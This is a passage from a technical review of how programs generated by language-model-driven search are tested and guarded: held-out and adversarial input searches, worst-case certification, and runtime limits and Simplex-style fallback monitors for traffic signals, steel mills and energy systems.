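The cause may be a cap in the higher-scoring program's code. The program gives a bonus to phases that have not had green for a long time, but limits it to 8 points. On Jinan 1, this program left an average of about 13 stopped vehicles per intersection, spread over four phases, so 8 points could often decide which phase went next. In Hangzhou's heavy traffic, the two programs left an average of about 104. Each stopped vehicle is then worth at least 0.7 points, apart from deductions when the road ahead is full. A phase with a dozen more stopped vehicles than another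 can therefore outscore it indefinitely despite the bonus, and drivers in the shorter queue may wait for most of the hour. The default program's bonus has no cap and grows with the number of waiting vehicles. *EvoSignal* did not test these rules separately, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

If an engineer uses the heavy-demand test to choose between the two programs, that test becomes a search scenario, and the chosen program's final result must come from new scenarios.

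### When the search scenarios are also the test

Many published results are measured under the same conditions that the search used to score programs. *EvolveSignal*, the 2025 study of fixed timing plans, reports a 20.1 per cent cut in average delay and a 47.1 per cent cut in stops at one simulated intersection. The search scored its candidates on three patterns of heavy demand, the prompt described those patterns to the model, and the reported gains are for the same three.

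Much of the gain comes from raising the baseline program's limit on cycle length. The baseline uses Webster's method, a 1958 formula that calculates a signal's cycle length from demand. For the traffic in these scenarios, the formula gives cycles of roughly 215 to 227 seconds, but the baseline limited them to 130 seconds, so it never ran the plan the formula calls for. The search raised this limit to 240 seconds.

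| Program | Average delay | Stops per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, limit of 130 seconds | 91.8 s | 1.19 |
| Baseline, limit of 240 seconds | 84.0 s | 0.70 |
| Program found by the search | 73.3 s | 0.63 |

An engineer could have made the change in the second row by editing one number. Compared with that stronger baseline, the generated program reduces delay by 13 per cent and the number of stops by 10 per cent. The other useful changes were counting right-turning traffic and correcting the assumed capacity of a shared lane. These are real improvements, but they were never tested in light traffic, and a driver who just misses a short left-turn phase in a 240-second cycle may wait more than three minutes.

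Home energy control has the same problem. In a simulated house, the best battery program found by Sommer and colleagues earned up to €6.20 in seven days, compared with a loss of €10.70 without a battery. The program nearly matched the best result they calculated was possible with perfect knowledge of future prices, sunshine and demand. This benchmark is useful because it shows how much a program could still improve. But a fixed random seed makes the simulated week repeatable, and the search improved its programs by running them on that simulation, so the result doesn't show what the program would earn in a week with different weather.

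A week-long test can also overstate a program's performance, because a program that empties its battery on the last evening sells energy that it would have needed the next morning. Sommer and colleagues calculated a second optimum in which the battery must finish at the level where it started, which is a better guide for a battery that will run for years.

Purnananda, Wruck and Guo (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Derived Control Policies for Residential EV Charging and Vehicle-to-Grid Energy Optimization*, used recorded data instead of formulas. Every five minutes, their programs set an electric car to charge from the grid, feed power back or do nothing. The simulation combines one Australian household's consumption and solar output with actual market prices. The best prompting strategy produced a program that made 118 per cent of the baseline's profit. Recorded data include oddities that a formula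 leaves out, but one household is a narrow sample. A convincing test would run the same code in other seasons and on other homes, particularly those with drivers who leave at irregular hours.

### The steel program that stopped rolling

Siboni and colleagues went further than these studies by also testing on 42 jobs outside the range of their search, such as thicker slabs, thinner targets and combinations of several changes. On the 81 ordinary jobs, the best program scored 60.9 and the three simple rules scored 46.7. On the 42 unusual jobs, the best program failed to finish five, while the simple rules failed to finish two.

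In one failure, the program had to roll a 100-millimetre slab down to 2 millimetres:

1. The slab reached a thickness of 5.400015 millimetres, so 3.400015 remained to be removed.
2. The mill allowed at most 3.4 millimetres in the next pass. The program makes its finishing pass only if the remainder is within that limit, and it missed the limit by 0.000015 millimetres.
3. It therefore used its ordinary rule, which asked for a reduction of about 0.5 millimetres.
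4. The simulated mill ignores any reduction below 1 millimetre, so the slab stayed as it was. The program saw the same thickness again and made the same request until the job ran out of passes.

This program had passed a formal check, in which software proved that for every valid input the program would never roll the slab too thin, exceed the permitted reduction or request a negative one. A program that stops making progress still satisfies all three requirements. After the test had failed, Siboni and colleagues identified another requirement that would have exposed the fault. The program must request at least 1 millimetre whenever at least 1 millimetre remains and the mill allows a pass of that size.

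Average performance was much more predictable. Across 156 programs from one set of searches, rankings on the ordinary and unusual jobs had a correlation of 0.94. In a smaller set of 18, which included the program that stalled, the correlation was 0.67. A good average on familiar conditions is therefore a reasonable way to choose a program, but it does not guarantee that the program will finish every job.

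A group of programs was safer than any single one. Siboni and colleagues picked four programs that complemented each other, simulated all four on each new job and kept the best result. One group finished 41 of the 42 jobs and another finished all of them. This works in a steel mill because the job is known in advance and a simulation takes less than a second. A traffic signal couldn't rely on the same method because there is no reliable forecast of the next hour's traffic to simulate.

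Siboni and colleagues excluded five crashed runs from their results, so their count of failures omits them. The programs crashed when the mill's reduction limit was 60 millimetres, a value beyond the range that the formal check covered. A test of readiness should count these crashes, because for an operator a crash is a failure whatever its cause.

### What the simulators leave out

All these results come from simulators, which give the program cleaner information than real equipment would. To test part of this difference, Siboni and colleagues added random errors of up to 5 per cent to the measured thickness, grain size, temperature, force and torque. Scores fell, but the selected programs finished every job in that test. Random errors are easier to handle than consistent ones because they partly cancel out over several readings, whereas a thermometer that always reads 5 per cent too high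 pushes every decision in the same direction.

Real measurements also arrive late. Engineers can check how much this matters before they touch any hardware by rerunning the held-out scenarios with readings that are 5, 10 or 15 seconds old. Some measurements may not be available at all. *EvoSignal*'s default program uses vehicle counts from the roads leading away from the intersection, as well as data from neighbouring intersections, but many signals lack the detectors or connections to supply them.

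Equipment fails in ways that random noise does not imitate. If the detector in a left-turn lane breaks and reports zero, a program that scores phases by counting stopped vehicles will give that lane no points, and drivers there will not get a green light however long the queue becomes. If the detector sticks at a high number instead, the program will keep giving green time to an empty lane at the expense of the others. Both faults take a few lines of code to simulate, and they should be in the test because they will occur at a signal that is in service for years.

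The simulator is also a source of error. Siboni and colleagues found that scores depend on the version of their simulation software, so they published the versions they used. If an update can change the result, the difference between the simulator and a real mill may change it more. Running a program in a second simulator is an easy way to find rules that depend on a quirk of the first. *EvoSignal* used CityFlow and Lei and colleagues used SUMO, so each program could be tested in the other simulator.

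These simulations also leave out how people respond to a new controller. In *EvoSignal*, a file fixes when each vehicle sets off, whatever the signals do. In a real city, drivers who notice that a road has become faster will start to use it, and the extra traffic can cancel part of the gain. The car-charging simulation models one household, which reacts to market prices without affecting them. If thousands of homes ran the same code, their cars would all start charging when the price fell below the same threshold, which could create a new peak in demand and raise the price of charging.

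## Searching for inputs on which the program fails

A test on random conditions will usually miss a failure that needs several unusual things to happen together. Suppose a traffic program fails only when demand is very heavy, most drivers turn left and a detector is broken, and each of these occurs independently in one hour out of 20. All three coincide in one hour out of 8,000. A test of 100 random hours has about a 1 per cent chance of including such an hour, but a city that runs the program at 500 intersections would encounter all three conditions at one of them every 16 hours on average.

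Recorded traffic may also miss the hour in which the program performs badly, and it leaves out anything that has not happened yet, such as the crowd leaving a new stadium after its first match. Even if the sample includes the bad hour, averaging the results may hide it.

Engineers can instead have software search for conditions that make the program fail. The software changes the conditions, runs the program under them and keeps the changes that make the program perform worse. This search is separate from the one that produces the program.

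### The largest gap

Let C(x) be the program's cost on input x, for example the average delay, and let C\*(x) be the lowest cost that any sequence of decisions could have achieved on the same input. The worst input in a stated set X is

x_worst = arg max [C(x) − C\*(x)], over all x in X

where "arg max" means the input that makes the bracket largest. Subtracting C\* matters because some inputs are bad under every program. A search for the highest delay alone would return a city-wide traffic jam.

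Take bin packing as an example. Items arrive one at a time and go into bins that each hold 10 units. The best-fit rule puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it, and opens a new bin if none does. Let X be the set of all orders of 12 items, six of size 3 and six of size 7. For every order, the optimal packing pairs each 3 with a 7 and fills six bins exactly.

| Order of arrival | Bins under best fit | Fewest possible | Gap |
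|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3, 7, 3 and so on | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 7, 7, three times over | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| all the 3s, then all the 7s | 8 | 6 | 2 |

In the last row, the 3s fill two bins to 9, so no 7 fits beside them and the 7s need six more bins. The resulting gap of 2 is the largest possible, and only 12 of the 924 possible orders produce it, so ten random orders have an 88 per cent chance of missing all 12. With 30 items of each size, the largest gap is 10 bins, and only 60 of about 118 quadrillion orders produce it. Random testing has almost no chance of finding one. An input search has a much better chance, because it can swap a few items at a time and build on the swaps that widen the gap.

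The result depends on the set X. If a warehouse always sends its largest items first, X contains a single order and the gap is zero. Part of the gap also comes from having to place each item without knowing which items will follow. A rule that gave every 3 its own bin would be optimal for the last row, but if the 7s never came, it would use six bins where two are enough.

Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, searched for inputs on which rules written by people perform badly. One of these rules sorts items by size and then packs them into bins. It can need eight bins for items that would fit into six. When they allowed at most 14 items, or only sizes that were multiples of a twentieth of a bin, the worst case fell to seven bins.

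Restricting the search to realistic inputs does not always make the failures much smaller. Microsoft's long-distance network used a rule that sends every small traffic demand along its shortest path and then routes the large ones as well as possible. In a five-node example, one small demand takes up capacity on two links that larger demands need, and the network carries 150 units instead of 250. On a network of 197 nodes, the search found a gap between the rule and the best possible routing of 33.9 per cent of total capacity. When the search was limited to patterns in which large demands stay between nearby nodes, as they mostly do in practice, the gap was still 33.4 per cent. Namyar and colleagues used the failing inputs to improve the rule. They sent small demands along the shortest path only between nodes that are close together, which made the gap 12.5 times smaller.

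### Scoring candidates on hard inputs

*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to improve the same Microsoft rule. Its system, Robusta, scores candidates by their largest gap on inputs known to be hard, whereas FunSearch and its successors usually use an average over random or recorded inputs.

In one experiment covering a single round of the search, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote ten candidates for each of four prompts. The plainest prompt only asked for a better rule. Another added examples of hard inputs, a third added examples with notes on where the rule's choices differed from the best ones, and the fourth added suggestions that the model had drawn from the examples and notes. Selecting the inputs in this way improved worst-case performance by at least 20 per cent per round, and the suggestions helped most.

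The full search ran for 50 rounds on a network of 20 nodes and 30 links. On 1,500 held-out hard inputs, the largest gap under Robusta's programs was 0.5 per cent of the original rule's, compared with 14 per cent for FunSearch. The average gap was also smaller. Using hard inputs explains only part of the improvement, because Robusta also divided the inputs into five groups and wrote a specialised program for each. The improvement was much smaller on a network about ten times as large, where Robusta cut the worst gap from 46 to 27 per cent.

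The original rule did badly on all the hard inputs, including the held-out ones. The new programs may have different weak points, which the experiment did not look for. The input search required a mathematical model of the rule, and Karimi and colleagues found that language models could not supply one for each new candidate. In *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization*, Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues (2026) have since removed the need for such a model with *MetaEase*, a tool that works directly from a program's source code.

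### New hard cases every five rounds

Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, renew the hard inputs while the search is running. Their goal is the program h that solves

max over h of [ min over s in B(S, ε) of score(h, s) ]

Here S is the set of search scenarios, and B(S, ε) contains every input within a distance ε of one of them. In words, they want the program whose worst score in the neighbourhood of the search scenarios is as high as possible. The method alternates between two loops:

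1. The model, GPT-5-mini, proposes candidates, and software scores them on the current set of inputs. For bin packing, the set starts with five sequences of 5,000 items.
2. Every five rounds, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm looks for a distribution of item sizes on which the best current program packs badly. It describes each distribution by 18 numbers, which mix nine basic shapes such as "mostly small items" or "two peaks".
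3. If a distribution lies further than ε from the nearest search scenario, the software pulls it back to that distance.
4. The worst sequence joins the set, the software rescores all the programs on it, and the first loop continues.

Liu and colleagues rank programs by their average score over the set of inputs rather than by their worst score, as the formula specifies, because a single odd input could otherwise decide every selection. A full run costs about $1.79 in model calls and needs roughly 17,900 program evaluations, compared with 5,000 for EoH, an earlier method that keeps its inputs fixed.

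The five starting sequences all came from Weibull distributions, and the tests used five other families of distributions. The table shows the percentage of extra bins each program used compared with a theoretical minimum, for 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200. ReEvo also keeps its inputs fixed, and EoH-S searches on 128 varied sequences.

| Method | Exponential sizes | Average of five families |
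|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.300 | 1.948 |
| EoH | 5.303 | 4.776 |
| ReEvo | 3.011 | 3.790 |
| EoH-S | 0.436 | 1.828 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 0.314 | 1.671 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 0.273 | 2.021 |

Liu and colleagues report that earlier methods degrade by up to 19 times when the distribution shifts. That figure is the ratio of EoH's result to RAISE's on exponential sizes (5.303 divided by 0.273), and does not measure how much either program got worse after the shift. In a test that needs roughly 1,470 bins, EoH's program wastes about 78, best fit 4.4 and RAISE's program 4.0. So the hard inputs mainly kept the search from producing a program far worse than best fit, which is a simple rule.

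RAISE's performance depends heavily on ε. With ε at 0.002, it had the best average in the table, but with two of the three other values tested, it did worse than best fit. An engineer has to choose ε before knowing how far conditions will shift. When Liu and colleagues removed the search for hard inputs, average waste across all their packing tests rose from 1.95 to 3.60 per cent. The contribution of the distance limit is less clear. Two variants loosened it in different ways, and one wasted 2.01 per cent while the other wasted 5.96 per cent.

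In job-shop scheduling and vehicle routing, where jobs and customers also arrive one at a time, RAISE's results were within 1.2 per cent of EoH's, and slightly worse for the largest fleet of vehicles.

### Comparing a program with the one it replaces

For many systems, nobody can compute the best possible result, so *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the hand-written program that the program search started from as its reference. Any valid input on which the generated program does worse than this reference counts as a weakness.

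Their software first reads the code that scores candidates and extracts the quantities that describe an input, such as the number of servers. A language model works out which combinations are valid, and the software checks this by running the hand-written program on them. Four agents then look separately for crashes, long running times, high memory use and worse solutions. A single agent worked poorly because, after finding a crash, it kept producing variations of it. The software also counts how often each line of the generated program runs, and favours inputs that run the code in a new way.

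Zhou and colleagues examined 30 programs written by three search systems and two models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) for five computing infrastructure tasks. They found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 cases of worse solutions. Given the same six hours, random testing and three other methods found none of the six cases of worse solutions, because these occurred only with particular combinations of settings.

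One of the crashes was in a program that decides how many copies a cluster should run of each "expert", a component of a large language model. The hand-written program adds one copy at a time, always for the expert with the highest load per copy. The generated program saves time by adding 20 copies at once from a list of the busiest experts. With 8 experts and 288 copies, the list has only 8 entries, and the program crashes when it tries to read the ninth. In another task, placing models on graphics processors, the search had replaced 45 lines of code with 456. The new program scored better on the search scenarios, but its running time grew much faster with the size of the cluster.

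Zhou and colleagues then built the check into the search. Each candidate faced 100 rounds of input search, and any weakness cost it so many points that it could not win. Higher scores are better in this table:

| Task | Hand-written program | Ordinary search | Search with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models on processors | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Ordering database transactions | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
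| Reordering data in prompts | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Copying experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |

In the first task, the gain disappeared. In the second, the gain shrank from 49 per cent to 3.9 per cent. In the last, the search with the check found a better program than the one without, but each search has only one reported score, so the difference could be luck. In the fifth task, moving data between cloud providers, neither search beat the hand-written program. When the model was only warned about the four kinds of weakness, the resulting programs still had at least one of them in every task.

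Under this very strict standard, a program fails if it produces even a slightly worse solution on one valid input, however unlikely. Best fit would fail, because a rule that gives every 3 its own bin beats it on the worst order in the example above. A program that passes may still have weaknesses that the input search missed, especially because Zhou and colleagues checked the final programs with the same software that they had used to guide selection.

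### Certifying the worst 5 per cent

Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, allow some regressions but limit how bad they can be. Their system, TAILOR, runs the candidate and the old program on the same input and subtracts the old program's cost from the candidate's, so a negative difference, Δ, means the candidate did better. The candidate's fitness is the average of the worst 5 per cent of these differences, or the worst five for 100 inputs. This measure is known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

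If this number is negative, the candidate must also be better on average over all inputs, because the remaining 95 per cent of differences are at least as good. The number also reveals something about the best possible result without anyone computing it. A candidate's gap to the optimum equals the old program's gap plus Δ. The worst-5-per-cent average of a sum can't exceed the sum of the two separate averages, and reaches it only if both are at their worst on the same inputs. Therefore

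CVaR(new gap) ≤ CVaR(old gap) + CVaR(Δ)

and if the last term is negative, the new program's worst gaps are smaller on average than the old one's.

A sample could give a negative number by luck, so TAILOR tests the finished program on about 28,000 fresh inputs and calculates an upper limit that holds with 99 per cent confidence. The calculation assumes that the worst 0.9 per cent of outcomes, which the sample may have missed, are as bad as they could possibly be. With M as the largest possible regression, the formula is approximately

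upper limit = 0.82 × (average of the worst 4.1 per cent in the sample) + 0.18 × M

If the upper limit is negative, the program gets its certificate. The guarantee assumes that real inputs follow the same distribution as the test inputs, that the test inputs are independent and were not used in the search, and that M is correct. It also applies to only one program at a time, so an engineer who tested ten programs no better than the old one would have up to a 10 per cent chance of certifying at least one.

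In the clearest comparison, requests to a language model arrive one at a time and compete for limited space on a graphics processor. The old program accepts requests in order of arrival until the space is full. Karimi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write replacements under different definitions of fitness, then tested them on five later days of recorded requests from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

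| Fitness | Average gain | Streams with a regression | Change in cost on the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Δ | 29.8% | 7.5% | +9.2% |
| Average Δ, with hard inputs added | 39.0% | 10.4% | +12.2% |
| RAISE | 35.5% | 7.4% | +8.6% |
| Worst 5% of Δ (TAILOR) | 12.3% | under 0.01% | −6.0% |
| Rule written by people | 6.2% | 0% | −2.4% |

The programs in the first row reject low-value requests to save space for more valuable ones that may come later. In short streams, the valuable requests never come and the space stays empty. RAISE's input search varied the values of requests but not the length of each stream, the feature that caused most of the failures. The second row included streams of different lengths, but its programs still regressed because large gains on long streams outweighed the losses on short ones. TAILOR's programs limit how many requests they reject early on, which almost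 eliminates the regressions but loses more than half of the average gain.

Improving the worst cases doesn't always mean accepting a smaller average gain. In assigning virtual machines to servers, TAILOR's programs had a 14 per cent larger average gain than programs selected for their average, and did better in the worst cases. Over seven tasks with five searches each, 24 of the 35 programs were certified. None were certified for an online packing task where items take up both processor time and memory. TAILOR ruled out an eighth task in advance because the old program was already optimal on 35.5 per cent of inputs, so no replacement could beat it in the worst 5 per cent of comparisons.

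The same study tested whether hard inputs from small problems, where the optimum is practical to compute, are enough. Karimi and colleagues used MetaEase to find the largest gaps from the optimum on small cases and used those gaps as the fitness score. In the online packing task, the resulting programs did worse than the old rule on 11 per cent of larger inputs, compared with 0.08 per cent for TAILOR's. A certificate also doesn't cover speed. Many certified programs for placing servers exceeded their time limit on new inputs, although the search had rejected candidates that were too slow on its own inputs.

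### From packing to traffic signals

None of these studies tested a controller for a physical system. In bin packing, what a program does with one item doesn't affect which item comes next, but at an intersection, the queues a program reads at noon depend on the signal phases it set at 11:59. An input search for a traffic program should therefore vary only what the program cannot influence, such as arrivals, breakdowns, detector faults and the starting queues, and then simulate the whole hour. If the search varied the queues at every step, it could report failures in situations the program would never reach.

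Failures are harder to find when they depend on the program's own earlier decisions. The steel program described earlier stalled at a particular thickness, which its previous passes had produced. An input search can choose the starting slab, but the program's decisions determine whether the slab reaches that thickness, and a tiny change in the starting slab may mean it never does.

The best possible result is also impractical to compute. In *EvoSignal*'s search scenario, the controller chooses among four signal phases 1,440 times, which allows about 10^867 different plans. The program can instead be compared with a conventional controller, such as MaxPressure, run on the same vehicle arrivals.

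Certification would be difficult for a different reason, the size of M. Testing two controllers on 28,000 simulated hours is practical, since it would take one processor core six and a half days at ten seconds of computing per hour of traffic. But without further analysis, M, the largest possible regression in average delay over an hour, is 3,600 seconds. This adds about 650 seconds to the upper limit, and a hundred times as many test hours would reduce that only to 65. Lei and colleagues' program beat MaxPressure by about five seconds on average. Even if it kept that lead in its worst hours, a certificate would require a proof that it never loses to MaxPressure by more than about 23 seconds.

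When the whole input is known in advance, a program can avoid this problem by computing both the old solution and its own and returning the better one, which makes M zero. A traffic signal can't do this because it can't undo a green light it has already given. Karimi and colleagues faced the same difficulty with requests that arrive one at a time, but could calculate M exactly because each program's decisions depended on only a few numbers, such as the remaining space and the count of rejected requests. A short whitelist makes this calculation more realistic for a single intersection, but a network of 12 intersections has far too many combinations of queues.

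An input search without a certificate is still useful for traffic, provided that someone who knows the site defines the set of allowed inputs. The set might include any demand that the approach roads can deliver, with at most one broken detector and one blocked lane at a time. If it allows 10,000 cars to appear in a minute, the search will return that unrealistic case instead of a useful one. If it contains only variations of last year's traffic, the search will miss demand that last year's data lacks, such as stadium traffic. Engineers can add the failures they find to the scenarios used in the program search, rerun it, and then do a fresh input search on the new program.

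## Runtime limits, priority rules and fallback controllers

Tests and input searches never find every fault, so engineers can give a generated program less authority than a controller normally has. The program proposes an action, and code that the model did not write decides whether to carry it out. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the authority of the unverified controller, which remains as hard to verify as before.

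As with the maximum wait discussed earlier, the safety argument then still holds if the program changes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for this, including that the program has no other way to reach the equipment.

### From a score to a green light

In *EvoSignal*, fixed code clips each score to between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, then replaces invalid numbers with zero. Because clipping comes first, a score that overflows to infinity becomes 1,000,000, and that phase is chosen. A score that is not a number (NaN, the result of subtracting infinity from infinity, for example) passes through the clipping and becomes zero. If all four scores are NaN, the tie goes to the first phase on the list, east–west through traffic. A program that returned only NaN would therefore keep that phase green for as long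 as it ran, without raising an error. Treating any invalid number as a failure and switching to a fallback controller would be safer.

Clipping has little effect on valid traffic scores because only their ranking matters. It is more useful when the output is a physical quantity. If a program outputs a battery charging rate of 50 kilowatts and the trusted code limits the rate to 5 kilowatts, the battery charges at 5 kilowatts.

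Trusted code also controls the timing. In *EvoSignal*, the simulator lets the program choose a phase only every 30 seconds and inserts five seconds of yellow at each change, whatever the scores are. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026), a study of bus priority, sets a minimum green of 20 seconds, a maximum green of 50 seconds and a yellow of 3 seconds. Its controllers can request a new phase every four seconds, but requests made before 20 seconds of green lapse, so the controllers have to repeat them. In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Optimization for Emergency-Priority Traffic Signal Control* (2026), every controller sends its requests through the same supervisor, which also inserts a step with all lights red before the next green.

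A maximum green ends the current phase, but the program can still alternate between the two through phases forever while a driver waits to turn left. A maximum wait, which needs a timer for each phase, prevents this. With *EvoSignal*'s timing, the rule could be that any phase that has gone 120 seconds without green goes next. Two phases can't reach the limit at the same decision, because they lost their green at different decisions. A phase's next green therefore starts at most 125 seconds after its last one ended, including five seconds of yellow. The rule depends only on a clock, so a broken detector cannot disable it. However, an empty left-turn lane may get 25 seconds of green every two and a half minutes.

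Other limits apply to how fast an output changes. A rate limit caps the change from one step to the next, while smoothing averages each new value with earlier ones. Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, combines smoothing with several other guards in a simulated radio transmitter. Here a language model acts at run time instead of writing a program. It periodically sets the priorities of eight channels and the total power budget, and an ordinary optimiser divides the power among the channels. Trusted code clamps the budget to a fixed range, and the optimiser scales its allocation to fit, so no reply from the model can break the power limit. Each proposal then counts for half:

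new budget = 0.5 × old budget + 0.5 × proposed budget

If the budget is 40 and the model proposes 20 by mistake, the budget falls to 30, and a correct proposal of 40 in the next round brings it back to 35. If the model keeps proposing 20, the budget is down to 21.25 after four rounds. Smoothing reduces the effect of a single bad output but only delays the effect of a repeated one, and it delays correct reactions to a sudden change just as much.

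Wadayama's system keeps the last valid settings when the model's reply is unusable. This is sensible for a power budget, but at an intersection the last valid output is a green light for one direction, which can't stay on indefinitely. A signal also can't average two phases to smooth its changes, so it needs a minimum green time instead.

A watchdog timer handles cases where no decision arrives. It is a counter, preferably in separate hardware, that the controller must reset at regular intervals. If the counter runs out, the watchdog restarts the controller or hands over to another one. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), engineers routinely use watchdogs to detect software that is running without making progress. A traffic program that normally finishes in microseconds could have a limit of one second, which leaves plenty of time for a fallback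 before the next phase is due. The controller should reset the counter only after a valid decision. If a background task resets it on its own schedule, the program can hang for hours without triggering the watchdog.

The system should also log each intervention. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for advice that language models give in industry, separates the roles in the same way. The model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator determines whether the action is eligible and reports the first check it failed. A similar log from a traffic signal would show if the limits had to correct a program every few minutes. Such a program may be safe, but someone should find out why it needs correcting so often.

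### Simplex: when to switch to the fallback

The standard design for switching between controllers is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the design to work on testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them while the system runs. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

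The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it meets all the safety requirements. It is recoverable if the safe controller can take over there and keep the system within the recoverable set from then on. A car speeding towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one.

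The tank from the earlier example has an inlet valve that needs eight seconds to close. Suppose the tank overflows at 100 centimetres and the inflow raises the level by at most 1 centimetre per second. The safe controller closes the valve. Assuming full flow until the valve is shut, the level rises by up to 8 centimetres after the command, so the highest recoverable level is 92. If the monitor checks once per second, the level can rise by another centimetre before the next check, so the monitor should switch to the safe controller when the level exceeds 91. If it checked only every ten seconds, it would have to switch at 82.

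*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of choosing the switching condition. Engineers can derive a formula in advance that looks one control step ahead, as in the tank example. They can also compute a fixed region of recoverable states in advance. The check then takes little computation, but the monitor usually switches earlier than necessary. Or they can have software prove at run time that the current state is recoverable, which restricts the generated program least, but the proof may not finish in time.

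Jäger and colleagues combine advance computation with information about the current situation. Their delivery robot must stay within one metre of its path. Before the robot drives, software computes the positions and headings from which a backup controller is certain to return to the path, separately for each range of curvature. During the drive, the monitor keeps only the states that are recoverable for every upcoming curvature. It predicts where the proposed command would take the robot and allows the command if at least one backup controller could recover from there. The same idea would help with the tank. If the inflow were known to stay below 0.2 centimetres per second, the monitor could switch at 98.2 centimetres instead of 91.

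The monitor only had to look one step ahead in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. Real motors and wheels do not follow those equations exactly, so for the physical robot, Jäger and colleagues first used a more detailed simulator to determine how far ahead the monitor had to look. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the robot's control period. On a PLC with a one-millisecond cycle, the average check would fit within the cycle, but the worst case would miss four cycles.

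The monitor also needs a condition for handing control back. If it did so as soon as the level in the tank fell to 91 centimetres, the two controllers could alternate every few seconds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum time under the safe controller so that the system can settle. Jäger and colleagues instead wait until the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path. The equivalent for the tank would be to hand control back at, say, 80 centimetres.

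Retries can undermine a monitor whose check is sometimes wrong. Wan and colleagues consider a check that passes an unsafe proposal 5 per cent of the time. If the controller keeps submitting unsafe proposals until one passes, and the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 40 per cent after ten proposals and 92 per cent after 50. A supervisor that goes down a program's ranking until it finds an acceptable phase works the same way. The remedy is to determine the whole set of safe actions first, with a single error rate for the set, and let the program choose only from it. A rule that depends on an exact clock, like the minimum green, does not have this problem.

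Simplex has a further weakness if all three parts share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the high-performance controller. An operating system crash can stop both the monitor and the safe controller, leaving nothing to keep the system safe, so the watchdog should be separate hardware.

### The monitor in the traffic cabinet

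Traffic engineers have long used a separate device to guard against the most dangerous fault, green lights for two crossing streams of traffic. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the regional council for the Kansas City area, explains that every intersection has a conflict monitor, also called a malfunction management unit, besides the signal controller. The monitor checks the signals themselves, so it can detect a conflict whether a bad program, a failed relay or an attacker caused it. It then overrides the controller and makes the lights flash.

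Road authorities set the rules for flashing operation at traffic signals. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* calls for flashing red in all directions after a malfunction, so every driver has to stop before proceeding. In California, Caltrans (2026) requires a flasher that is independent of the controller and keeps working when the controller is removed or switched off. In Florida, FDOT forbids going straight from green to red without yellow, but allows the conflict monitor to start flashing operation at any time, since an abrupt change is less dangerous than leaving two conflicting greens on.

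A generated program that only scores prepared phases should never trigger this monitor, but the monitor does not check whether the program chooses well among them. It would not trigger if the left-turn phase never got a green light, or if an ambulance sat at a red light.

### Ambulances, breakdowns and buses in a fixed order

Lei and colleagues use a fixed priority rule for unusual events. Their system has five scoring programs, and trusted code picks one according to what its detectors report:

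1. emergency, if an emergency vehicle is within 200 metres upstream;
2. breakdown, if a vehicle has stood still for more than 120 seconds for a reason other than a red light;
3. bus, if a bus is on any approach;
4. congestion, if the queue is longer than it was for 90 per cent of the last five minutes;
5. ordinary traffic.

If several events coincide, the one highest on the list determines which program runs. The search cannot change this order. The order also means the designers don't need a separate program for every combination of events. A language model wrote four of the programs, and the congestion program is a hand-tuned rule. The published bus program uses no bus variable, so a bus determines when that program runs but not which phase it favours.

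Lei and colleagues ran the searches for the three generated event programs inside the complete system, holding the other programs fixed. Event programs from separate searches failed badly when added to the system, because those searches had selected them for handling all traffic rather than only the moments when their event occurs.

The table shows the average delay of ambulances in seconds.

| Scenario | Full system | MaxPressure | PI-Light | Neural controller | Fixed timing |
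|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance every 5 minutes | 14.7 | 42.3 | 55.2 | 78.5 | 385.2 |
| Ambulance every 2 minutes | 11.2 | 72.3 | 78.5 | 95.3 | 425.8 |
| Ambulance every 5 minutes, plus breakdown | 18.5 | 55.3 | 62.4 | 82.7 | 352.5 |

The fixed order works for at least one mix of events for which no program had been written or selected, the combination in the last row. The other four controllers cannot recognise an ambulance. The last column also matters when choosing a fallback. Fixed timing is attractive because it needs no detectors, but an engineer who switches to it should keep an emergency rule running alongside it.

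### A handwritten emergency rule

Lei and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which they kept the detector and the priority order but replaced the generated programs with two handwritten rules. When the detector reports an ambulance, the signal switches immediately to the phase the ambulance needs, and at all other times MaxPressure controls the traffic. Delays are again in seconds, and "all" means the average over all vehicles.

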